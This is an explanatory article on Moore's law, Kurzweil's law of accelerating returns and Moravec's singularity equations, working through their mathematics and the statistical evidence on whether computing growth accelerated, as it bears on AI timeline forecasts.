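# Moore's Law, Accelerating Returns and AI Timelines

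## What do Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns each claim?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, an American chemist who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, published the first version in 1965. People also use the phrase loosely for any steady exponential improvement in computing, such as a regular fall in the price of a calculation. The law of accelerating returns is a broader thesis that the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil set out at length in a 2001 essay. Kurzweil held that information technologies keep improving exponentially as one underlying technology replaces another, and that the rate of improvement itself rises.

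Moore's law and the law of accelerating returns both extrapolate from past data, and neither is a law of physics. Their predictions barely differ over a year or two, but can differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over several decades. This matters for AI timelines, the forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level, such as matching human experts, because they usually span decades.

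### Moore's two forecasts

In 1965 Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the few companies making integrated circuits. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon carrying many electronic components, including transistors, which act as switches. Most circuits were still wired together by hand from separate parts. Moore (1965) explained in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* that a simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it held, so each added component lowered the cost per component. Past a certain point, though, defects ruined too many of the crowded chips, and the cost per component rose again. The number of components that minimized the cost per component therefore depended on the technology of the time. Moore put that number at 50 per chip in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when each component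 would cost a tenth as much to make.

The number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component had been doubling roughly every year. Moore based this on a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the forecast. He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he predicted 65,000 components per chip in 1975. That is ten doublings from 64 components, about the number on a chip Fairchild was then preparing (64 × 2¹⁰ = 65,536).

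Ten years later, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that complexity had doubled about once a year. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning layouts that wasted less of the surface on wiring and insulation. He expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep shrinking, but cleverness could add at most another factor of four, because a new kind of memory chip, the charge-coupled device, already packed its parts about as tightly as geometry allowed. He concluded that the doubling time, about a year until then, might lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

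Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* points out that Moore's two statements count slightly different things: components on the cheapest chips in 1965, and on the most complex chips in 1975. The first forecast was also less accurate than its reputation suggests. The memory chip that Moore used as his 1975 data point had about 32,000 components, half the predicted number, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*. Moore correctly predicted the slower rate that followed, but he expected the slowdown to happen gradually by 1980. Mollick (2006) found that it came almost at once because that type of memory failed commercially. Mollick concludes that Moore's law is a series of different laws, each replacing the last as the industry changed, and that these revisions made it look like a single accurate prediction. A forecaster who cites it as fifty years of evidence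 for one constant rate is therefore overstating the record.

### How the phrase came to cover speed and price

Moore credited the name to Carver Mead, a fellow engineer. Its meaning later drifted. Tuomi traced how writers extended the law to the processing power of a chip, then to the power of whole computers, and then to the cost of a given amount of computing. Writers usually quoted 18 months as the time for power to double or cost to halve. Moore disowned the figure: "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." He said a colleague at Intel got it by combining the two-year rule with the rise in clock frequency, the number of steps a processor takes each second. The figure does fit transistor counts in memory chips, which doubled about every 18 months, IEEE Spectrum reported, while those in processors, which are harder to design, took about two years.

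Each extension adds an assumption that Moore's component count did not need. Processing power grows with the component count only if designers can use the extra components. Whole computers improve at the same rate only if memory, storage and software improve along with the processor, and prices fall at that rate only if manufacturers pass on the savings. Intel's *Press Kit* now includes cost in its definition, which is a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". Tuomi argued that any of these versions might be true, but that evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

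The choice of doubling time also matters. In ten years, a quantity grows 1,024-fold if it doubles every year, about 100-fold if it doubles every 18 months, and 32-fold if it doubles every two years. Tuomi calculated that over four decades, growth with a one-year doubling time exceeds growth with a three-year doubling time by about eight orders of magnitude.

### Exponential and superexponential growth

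A quantity grows exponentially if every equal stretch of time multiplies it by the same factor. With a starting value x₀ and a doubling time T, its value after t years is

x(t) = x₀ · 2^(t/T)

Such a curve looks almost flat for a long time on an ordinary chart and then shoots upward, which hides the early growth. A logarithmic chart makes the early growth visible by giving every doubling the same height, whether from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper.

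Growth is superexponential if the doubling time shrinks, and its line on the logarithmic chart bends upward. The table compares two imaginary computers that both start at a speed of 1. The steady one doubles its speed every two years. The accelerating one takes four years to double at first, then two years from year 4, and one year from year 8.

| Year | Steady: speed | Steady: height on log chart (doublings) | Accelerating: speed | Accelerating: height on log chart (doublings) |
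|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 12 | 64 | 6 | 128 | 7 |

The steady computer gains two units in every period, while the accelerating one gains one, then two, then four. The accelerating computer is still behind at year 8, and any short piece of its curve looks nearly straight, so it takes a long run of data to tell the two kinds of growth apart.

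In the accelerating column, the growth rate itself doubles every four years. Because the rate grows exponentially, this is called double exponential growth, and the quantity becomes enormous but is finite at every date. Under hyperbolic growth, the formula gives infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. For example, if the first doubling takes four years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the waiting times (4 + 2 + 1 + ½ and so on) add up to eight years, so the formula gives infinity in year 8. Kurzweil's model of computing is double exponential. He uses "singularity" to mean technological change so fast that it breaks with all earlier human history, and he said explicitly that growth rates remain finite.

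### Kurzweil's first claim: continuation

Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The measure was price-performance, the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Integrated circuits appear only in the later part of such a chart, yet the growth runs right through it. Kurzweil divided the history into five computing paradigms, his word for the underlying hardware technologies:

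- electromechanical calculators, such as those that tabulated the 1890 United States census
- machines built from relays, which are switches worked by electromagnets
- vacuum tubes, as in the computer with which the broadcaster CBS predicted Eisenhower's election in 1952
- separate transistors
- integrated circuits, the only paradigm to which Moore's law in the strict sense applies

On this account, each paradigm follows an S-curve. Improvement is slow at first, then rapid, and then levels off as the technology nears its limits. The simplest formula with this shape is the logistic equation, dx/dt = a·x·(1 − x/L), where L is the limit. While x is far below L, the factor (1 − x/L) is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches L, the factor goes to zero and growth stops. Kurzweil accepted that Moore's law was an S-curve and expected it to end by 2019, but he denied that computing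 as a whole would level off with it.

Kurzweil's favourite illustration is the vacuum tube. In a talk published by Edge, he recounted how engineers kept shrinking tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum inside. By then transistors were already used in radios and other small niches, and computing switched to them. He added that when a technology is visibly nearing its limits, the pressure to replace it grows, so research on its successor speeds up. Firms also have a commercial incentive to switch early, since one that adopts a technology that is still improving rapidly can overtake one that stays with a mature design.

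This is a reasonable account of why successors tend to arrive, but it does not guarantee one. The logistic equation describes a single technology and has no term for what follows it. The historical support is four transitions between technologies, and in the one Kurzweil described most fully, a working substitute already existed. Computing may also be an unusually favourable case. A chip consists of vast numbers of near-identical parts, so a way to shrink one part improves the whole chip, and makers of cars or aircraft have no comparable option. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth paradigm. Whether they can replace flat silicon as transistors replaced tubes depends on the particular technologies.

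### Kurzweil's second claim: acceleration

Kurzweil's 49 machines formed an upward curve on the logarithmic chart, where he had expected a straight line. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and about one year by 2000. He interpreted this as double exponential growth and argued that it came from feedback, with better computers helping engineers design the next ones and success attracting more money.

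Kurzweil presented continuation and acceleration as parts of one law, and readers have often accepted or rejected them together, but they are logically separate. Suppose that every paradigm multiplies price-performance by 1,000, or about ten doublings, before it flattens. If each paradigm takes 20 years, the chain of S-curves follows a straight line on the logarithmic chart, with a doubling time of two years. If successive paradigms take 20, 15 and 10 years, the chain bends upward. If they take 20, 30 and 40 years, it bends downward, even though a new paradigm arrives each time the old one flattens. A list of successive paradigms is therefore not enough to show acceleration. Acceleration also does not require a change of paradigm, since the doubling time shortened from two years to one within the era of integrated circuits.

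Kurzweil did not always distinguish the two laws. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computers were doubling in power at constant cost in less than a year, and that this trajectory had been going on for 110 years. He also put the gain over the past century at a trillionfold, which is about 40 doublings, or one every two and a half years on average. By his own figures, then, a doubling time of under a year could describe only the most recent part of that period.

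### Which quantity is growing?

Disputes about whether "Moore's law" still holds often arise because people measure different things. The main measures are the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of a chip or computer, price-performance, and the computing done per unit of energy. These rose together for several decades because smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster and used less power, but one can improve without the others. Kurzweil preferred price-performance to the transistor count because it also reflects improvements in computer design, such as working on several instructions at once.

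Performance and performance per dollar can grow at different rates. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300, a recent AI chip, delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the company's P100 from 2016. It also costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so performance per dollar rose only about 37-fold. Performance therefore doubled about 7.6 times, and performance per dollar about 5.2 times.

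Even "speed per dollar" can be measured in more than one way. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasting, found that since the 1940s the number of instructions per second that a dollar buys has grown tenfold about every five years, a doubling time of 1.5 years. For floating-point operations per second, the usual measure for scientific and AI computing, a tenfold gain took about 7.7 years, a doubling time of 2.3 years. Training compute, the total number of operations used to train an AI model, differs from both measures because developers can raise it by buying more chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months for the training compute of leading language models since 2020, and 1.7 years for the performance per dollar of AI chips since 2023.

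### Why AI forecasters cared

Kurzweil and others dated human-level AI partly by estimating when a computer of a given price would match the processing capacity of a human brain. Kurzweil regarded such hardware as necessary but not sufficient, and his date of 2029 for human-level AI also allowed time for brain research to supply the software. For a given hardware target, the forecast date depends on the assumed growth curve, and the choice of curve matters more when the target is further away. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil projected that $1,000 of computing would match one human brain around 2023 and ten billion brains around 2049. That requires 33 doublings in 26 years, or one every nine and a half months, so the projection assumes that the doubling time, which was one year in 2000, keeps shrinking. If the doubling time stayed at one year from 2023 on, the later milestone would move to 2056,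 and with Moore's two years it would move to 2089.

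## What feedback would make computing grow faster than exponentially?

Computing grows faster than exponentially only if its growth rate rises, which shortens the doubling time. Kurzweil attributed the shrinking doubling time to feedback, saying that better computers help engineers design the next ones. But feedback can also produce ordinary exponential growth. A savings account earns interest on its interest, yet at a fixed rate its balance always takes the same time to double. The doubling time would shrink if the bank paid a higher rate on larger balances.

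Several writers have used differential equations to work out whether computing grows exponentially or faster. A differential equation gives how fast a quantity changes, usually in terms of its present size. In these equations, small changes in the assumptions turn steady growth into growth that reaches infinity at a definite date.

### Kurzweil's equations

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil started with two quantities. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is "world knowledge" about how to design and build them. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing power:

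V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and dW/dt is the rate at which W changes. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows in proportion to itself. The solution is

W = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the starting level and e is about 2.718. Computing power follows the same curve, with a constant doubling time of about 0.69/(c₁c₂). A loop in which computers help to design computers therefore gives only Moore's law in the loose sense, a steady exponential.

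To obtain acceleration, Kurzweil added a third quantity, N, for the resources that society devotes to computing. He assumed that N grows exponentially, N = c₃e^(c₄t), and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to N times V. The equation becomes

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t) · W

and its solution is

W = W₀ · exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · e^(c₄t))

where exp(x) is another way of writing e^x, and W₀ is now only a scaling constant. One exponential sits inside another, so this is double exponential growth.

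Dividing the equation by W gives the growth rate, (dW/dt)/W = c₁c₂N. Knowledge and computing power both cancel out, so the growth rate rises only when N rises. The table counts the doublings of computing power in three imaginary histories that all begin with a doubling time of two years.

| Year | N constant | N doubles every ten years | N doubles by year 10, then stays constant |
|---|---|---|---|
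| 10 | 5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 21.6 | 17.2 |
| 30 | 15 | 50.5 | 27.2 |

If N keeps growing, the doubling time falls to one year by year 10 and to three months by year 30. If N stops growing in year 10, the doubling time stays at one year. By year 30 the two cases differ by 23 doublings, a factor of about ten million.

The double exponential thus follows from an assumption about budgets, which Kurzweil supported by citing the economy's exponential growth. Computing budgets can outgrow the economy only while computing takes a rising share of it. Once that share levels off in an economy growing at 3% a year, N takes 23 years to double, and so does the growth rate of computing power.

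Kurzweil's 2001 essay contains the same model with a different solution. The formula printed there is

V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t)

which Kurzweil called a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula equals Ca · Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). The exponent contains t squared, where a double exponential would have an exponential function of t. The growth rate in the printed formula rises by a fixed amount each year, for example from 10% to 20%, 30% and 40%. In a double exponential it rises by a fixed factor, from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80%. Both are superexponential, but they soon part. The essay's starting equations do lead to a double exponential, so the mistake lies in solving them, and the 2005 appendix corrects it.

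### Moravec's equations

Kurzweil called V = c₁W a conservative assumption, because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already tried the multiplicative version in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). The paper aims to formalize mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's expectation that machines of greater than human intelligence would abruptly speed up progress. For example, if one discovery halves the work in a calculation, another doubles the computing done by a given number of circuits, and a third doubles the number of circuits on a chip, together they raise computing power eightfold. Moravec expressed this as V = exp(W), in units that remove all the constants.

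If a fixed number of people do the research unaided, knowledge grows at a steady rate, dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = e^t, which is again Moore's law in the loose sense. This version has no feedback, yet it produces the same curve as Kurzweil's basic loop. So a straight line on a logarithmic chart is not evidence that computers have been helping to improve computers.

Moravec then let computers do all the research, so that dW/dt = V. Since V = exp(W), the equation can be rearranged as exp(−W)·dW = dt. Integrating both sides, with the constant set to zero, gives −exp(−W) = t, and so

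V = −1/t

Time t is negative here and rises to zero. Computing power V is 0.01 at t = −100, 0.1 at t = −10, 1 at t = −1 and 10 at t = −0.1. Each tenfold gain takes a tenth as long as the one before, and V becomes infinite at t = 0.

Moravec considered a mixture of people and computers the most realistic case. With dW/dt = 1 + V, the solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which looks like Moore's law for a long time and then rises to infinity at t = 0. If the original doubling time is two years, computers contribute a twentieth as much as people just under nine years before t = 0. V is then only about 5% above the plain exponential, so past hardware data would give almost no warning. Computers match the human contribution two years before t = 0.

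Moravec called his starting assumption, V = exp(W), "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger store of knowledge may take more computing. He tried weaker forms, such as V = exp(√W) and V = exp(W^¼), and found that growth still reached infinity in a finite time. A test given by the philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows why. Gaining a small amount of knowledge dW takes a time dW/V, so the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/V. If that integral is finite, the growth has a finite-time singularity. Starting from W = 0, the integral is 1 time unit for exp(W), 2 for exp(√W) and 24 for exp(W^¼), so the weaker assumptions only delay the singularity.

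The infinity disappears when V = W, as in Kurzweil's basic loop, but returns when V = W². Moravec got the square by assuming that both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge.

This is very close to Kurzweil's model with resources. Both multiply the power of a computer by the quantity of computing in use. Kurzweil had that quantity grow on a fixed schedule regardless of knowledge, which produced a double exponential, while Moravec had it grow with knowledge, which produced a model that reaches infinity in finite time. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, saw no clear reason for Kurzweil's choice, since better technology presumably makes the economy richer and so pays for more computers. Recent economic models include that link. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues,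 2026) combines a technological feedback loop with an economic one, in which higher output finances further research.

### The exponent that separates the cases

Moravec's cases are easier to compare as equations for computing power alone. The table leaves out the steady human contribution in cases where computers do the research.

| Power from knowledge | Who does the research | Equation for V | Result |
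|---|---|---|---|
| V = exp(W) | people | dV/dt = V | exponential |
| V = exp(W) | computers | dV/dt = V² | infinite at a finite date |
| V = W | computers | dV/dt = V | exponential |
| V = W² | computers | dV/dt = 2V^1.5 | infinite at a finite date |

All four have the form

dW/dt = k · W^a

where W may now stand for knowledge or for computing power, and k sets the initial speed. The exponent a measures the strength of the feedback. If a = 1, doubling W doubles the speed of progress, and the growth rate stays the same. If a = 2, doubling W quadruples the speed of progress, so the growth rate doubles.

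Take W = 1 at the start and k = 0.1 per year. For a = 1, the solution is W = e^(0.1t), which doubles every 6.9 years forever. For a = 2, dividing by W² and integrating gives 1 − 1/W = 0.1t, or

W = 1/(1 − 0.1t)

W reaches 2 after 5 years, 4 after 7.5 years and 8 after 8.75 years. In year 10 the denominator is zero and W is infinite. For any a above 1, the date of infinity is

T = 1/(k · (a − 1) · W₀^(a−1))

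| a | W in year 5 | W in year 9 | W in year 9.9 | Infinite in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | never |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | never |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.57 | 2.84 | year 100 |
| 1.5 | 1.78 | 3.31 | 3.92 | year 20 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 10 | 100 | year 10 |

Moravec was surprised that just squaring W was enough to produce a singularity, and he returned to the subject four years later. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) wrote the exponent on W as (n + 1)/n and obtained W = (n/(n − t))^n, which is infinite at t = n. As n grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the singularity comes later, but it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

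Exponents on either side of 1 are hard to tell apart in practice because they produce similar data for a long time. With a = 1.1, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, against 6.9 for the plain exponential. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) treated progress as a series of separate improvements arriving at random intervals, and calculated how many an observer must see to tell acceleration from a constant rate. For improvements of 10% each, an exponent of 1.39 (their illustrative value, from current estimates of returns to AI research) and a 5% chance of error, their formula gives about 29 improvements, by which time capability would have grown about 16-fold. The calculation also assumes that the observer sees every improvement the moment it arrives and knows the initial rate exactly. Detecting acceleration is much harder with data on a few dozen old computers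 whose prices are uncertain.

The value of a also depends on what W measures. In Moravec's V = W², the exponent is 2 for knowledge and 1.5 for computing power, although both become infinite on the same date. Ord notes that a logarithmic scale can turn exponential growth into linear growth but cannot make an infinite quantity finite. Calling progress "superexponential" therefore means little without a stated scale.

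### Why Kurzweil rejected the infinite solutions

In his appendix, Kurzweil includes the equation dW/dt = W^a and acknowledges that any a above 1 leads to a singularity. He rejected such solutions because "it is hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources", and because he thought that past trends matched a double exponential. He instead called the coming change a singularity by analogy with the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outside observer can hardly see (Kurzweil, 2006, *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*).

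Sandberg lists nine meanings of "singularity", including accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and infinite progress in finite time. He classes Kurzweil's model as accelerating change and self-improving technology, and Moravec's as both of those plus infinite progress. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish only two types of growth explosion, those that stay finite (Type I) and those that reach infinity at a definite date (Type II), and they put Kurzweil in Type I.

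Finite matter and energy rule out infinite computing power, as well as exponential or double exponential growth that continues forever. A formula that reaches infinity may still describe growth well until growth hits a limit, just as an exponential describes the early part of an S-curve. Sandberg found few people, if any, who consider literal infinity plausible, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does.

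Human population is a real example of such feedback. In their 1960 paper *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population growth, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported at the time that von Foerster did not really believe this would happen. The economist Michael Kremer later proposed a mechanism in which more people make more inventions and better technology feeds more people. This makes the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is the case a = 2. Ord reports that Kremer found roughly this pattern in the very long-run data. But population growth has departed from the hyperbola since about 1970, and Li and colleagues noted that the world's population was still finite a month before the predicted date. The feedback apparently lasted for a very long time, but nothing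 in the equation could predict when it would weaken.

Growth may also accelerate over a long record without any smooth feedback. Sandberg describes a study in which the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output with three exponential periods. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting period, every 909 years in the farming period and every 6.3 years in the industrial period. The three exponentials fitted the data better than a hyperbola did.

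Kurzweil also offered a second derivation of the double exponential, which needs no separate schedule for resources. He argued that a network of n users is worth n · log(n), because each user gains from the others, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Applying this to knowledge, he wrote

dW/dt = W + W · ln W

where ln is the natural logarithm. Setting u = ln W turns this into du/dt = 1 + u. If W starts at 1, then u = e^t − 1 and W = exp(e^t − 1), a double exponential.

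Even a slight change to the logarithmic factor can change the derivation's result. Moravec showed in 2003 that squaring the factor brings the infinity back, and Ord showed that raising it to any power above 1 does too. The analogy is also loose, since a network's value to its users differs from the speed at which engineers make discoveries. Nobody has measured that speed accurately enough to tell a logarithm from a small power of W.

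Kurzweil's equations leave out the time that each round of improvement takes, and this delay supports his conclusion better than the equations do. In a differential equation, every gain in computing power speeds up research instantly. In reality, engineers must design a chip, build it and put it to use before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. With a = 2, k = 1 and a starting value of W = 1, W becomes infinite after one year in the continuous equation. If W instead increases by W² once a year, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. That growth is roughly double exponential, and W is finite in every year. Li and colleagues also found that any fixed delay keeps growth finite in their delayed-feedback models.

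Growth can then reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds shorten towards zero fast enough for infinitely many of them to fit into that time. Ord considers this very unlikely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, for example, takes decades. Doing the research on faster computers might shorten such rounds considerably, but a factory still needs time to make a chip. For hardware, this is a stronger argument than Kurzweil's appeal to finite resources, because it applies long before matter or energy runs short.

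### Which assumptions are weakest?

Ord builds on an equation from the economist Charles Jones that separates the assumptions hidden in the exponent. The speed of progress is proportional to L^λ · W^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, and less than 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If computers supply all the labour, L grows in proportion to W, and so

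a = 1 + λ − β

Growth is exponential if λ equals β, and reaches infinity in finite time if λ exceeds β. Kurzweil's basic loop has λ = β = 1.

It is uncertain how knowledge adds up. Many hardware innovations multiply one another's effects, which makes V = c₁W look too cautious. Others replace what came before, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, so we can't multiply the gains from every invention together. The truth probably lies between Kurzweil's version and Moravec's, but that range includes both steady growth and growth to infinity.

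The assumption that discovery speeds up in proportion to computing power is harder to defend for the past. Aghion and colleagues estimate that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War. In Moravec's model with computers doing all the research, the growth rate equals V, so it too would have risen by a factor of 10¹¹. It did not, because people did the research and computers helped with parts of it. Aghion and colleagues argue more generally that progress depends on what is "essential but hard to improve". A faster computer can simulate a circuit sooner, but it does little to shorten an engineer's wait for a test chip from the factory. This objection would be weaker if machines did most of the work, including the experiments.

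The assumption of constant returns to resources is the weakest, and Kurzweil's own figures are evidence against it. In his model, the growth rate is proportional to N, the resources devoted to computing. The growth rate of the curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines rises 3.4-fold per century, which implies that N grew by only about 1.2% a year. Yet he put spending on computing at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, after a century that began with little more than tabulating machines. If N in fact grew by 10% a year, each doubling of resources raised the growth rate by only about 9%, whereas the model requires 100%.

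Diminishing returns of that size would not stop computing from improving, but accelerating it would take a very large increase in research effort. Handing the research to machines would not necessarily remove the diminishing returns. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing in a pond where the easy catches go first. An AI might be better than people at finding ideas, and might cope better with the growing amount that a researcher has to learn, but the remaining ideas would still be the harder ones to find.

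## Did computing speed up over the twentieth century?

Computing improved much faster at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning, but it is less clear that it accelerated as Kurzweil described. His double exponential requires the doubling time to shrink steadily, whereas the longest record shows two abrupt jumps, around 1945 and 1985, with a slowdown between them. Statisticians who tested several long series could reject a single steady exponential but could not tell a smooth acceleration from a sudden break.

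### Two jumps and a slowdown

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gives prices and speeds for 253 devices, from the abacus and nineteenth-century calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, defined one unit of computing power as the speed of a person who, working by hand, adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He included interest, depreciation and running expenses in the cost of each machine and adjusted for inflation.

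No single test of speed suits both an adding machine and a modern processor, so Nordhaus chained several measures together. Up to about 1944, he used the time a machine took to add. For the following decades, he used counts of instructions per second and formulas that also included memory and word length, the number of digits a machine handles at once. From the mid-1980s on, he used benchmarks, which are standard sets of programs that testers run on different computers. By this measure, the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, nearly all of it after 1945.

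To see how the pace changed, Nordhaus fitted a spline, here a chain of straight lines on a logarithmic chart, to 235 observations. The lines join at 1945 and every ten years after that, and the slope of each gives the rate at which costs fell in that period. The rates use natural logarithms, so at a rate r, the cost after one year is e^(−r) times what it was. A rate of 45%, for example, means a fall of 36% in a year. The doubling time of price-performance, in years, is 0.693 divided by r.

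| Period | Annual fall in cost (natural-log rate) | Doubling time of price-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | about 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| From 1995 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

The margin of error around 0.6% includes zero, so price-performance may not have improved at all before 1945, and the figure of 115 years is not meaningful in itself. The two jumps are more than six times their standard errors. The fall to 22% is weaker evidence, at just under two standard errors, and the other changes are small enough to be noise. Nordhaus found that 1944 was the single year that best divided the record, though neighbouring years did almost as well.

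Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown or date it firmly, since a second method, which compared the median machine of each decade, put it in the 1960s and 1970s. The second jump is also hard to reconcile with a theory based on successive computing paradigms. Relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs all arrived around the first jump, but no new paradigm arrived around 1985. Nordhaus noted that the gains of the three decades before he wrote had come from one basic design, running on microprocessors descended from a 1971 Intel chip.

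The data don't look much like Kurzweil's fitted curve, whose growth rate rises about 13% per decade, or 3.4-fold per century. In Nordhaus's record, the growth rate fell by half between the first post-war decade and the fourth. It then rose 3.4-fold from one period to the next, an increase that takes a century on Kurzweil's curve.

### Testing six long series

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tested a broader set of measures than Nordhaus, who measured one quantity. It used data that Koh and Magee had published in 2006 on storing information, sending it along cables, and calculating. Each task has one series for performance and another for performance per dollar. Five of the six series reach back into the nineteenth century, and the calculating series run from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits.

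Koh and Magee fitted a straight line to each series on a logarithmic chart. Like them, Nagy and colleagues kept only devices that beat every earlier one. This works well with incomplete records, because the researcher needs to find only the best device of each period. Nagy and colleagues then dropped two of the assumptions behind the straight line.

One assumption was that the errors are independent. But if the best computers of 1960 lie above the trend, those of 1962 probably do too, so the two points provide less evidence than two independent points would. A researcher who ignores this can mistake a chance run of high points for a bend in the trend. Nagy and colleagues therefore allowed the errors to be correlated, with the correlation weakening as the gap in years grows.

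The other assumption was the straight line itself. They replaced it with

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

where y is performance, α sets the starting level, β sets the speed, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula turns into e^(α + βt), the plain exponential. Differentiating it gives

dy/dt = β · y^(1−λ)

This is again the feedback equation dW/dt = k·W^a, with a = 1 − λ, so if λ is negative, W reaches infinity at a finite date.

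The same formula shows how the doubling time changes. Dividing dy/dt by y gives the growth rate, β/[1 + λ(α + βt)], and the doubling time at that rate is

T = (ln 2/β) · [1 + λ(α + βt)]

Time enters only through the term λβt. The β in that term cancels the β outside the brackets, so the doubling time T changes by λ ln 2 every year. If λ were −0.05, the doubling time would shorten by 0.035 years each year, or about four months per decade. A doubling time of three years would then reach zero after 87 years, when the singularity occurs.

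Nagy and colleagues found λ to be below zero by a statistically significant amount in all six series, so they rejected the plain exponential. The dates at which the fitted curves reached infinity were too uncertain to be meaningful. Nagy and colleagues did not expect performance to become infinite anyway, and took the result as a sign that the trends might not last. The six rejections are also not independent, because three of the series are the other three adjusted for price.

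A negative λ also does not show that computers were speeding up the design of computers, because Nagy and colleagues derived their formula, in an appendix, from a model without feedback. In that model, each record-breaking device needs many separate advances and appears when the last of them is ready. With some further assumptions about cost, the statistics of these last arrivals can produce growth that is slower than exponential, exponential or superexponential, depending on λ.

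### Could a single break produce the same result?

Nagy and colleagues fitted two other curves that bend upward. One was Kurzweil's double exponential. The other was two exponentials joined at the date that fitted best, so its growth rate changes only once.

A curve with more adjustable numbers, or parameters, nearly always fits better, whether or not it is right. To correct for this they used the Bayesian information criterion,

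BIC = k · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points, and L measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. An extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than √n times as probable, which for 25 points means five times. The plain exponential had four parameters, the hyperbola and the double exponential had five, and the joined exponentials had six.

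Despite the larger penalty, the joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola in five of the six series, all except bandwidth. The double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four of the six. Nagy and colleagues considered the differences much too small to rank the three curves. They put the double exponential third "in a very close race" but said it might still predict best.

A finding of superexponential growth over a whole record thus doesn't show that growth was still accelerating at the end of it. Suppose a technology's doubling time was 20 years until 1945 and has been two years since. Its growth rate has been constant since 1945, but the whole record still bends upward on a logarithmic chart, and a hyperbola fitted to it will have a negative λ. A forecaster who took that λ to mean continuing acceleration would expect the doubling time to drop below two years soon,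 even though it hasn't changed since 1945.

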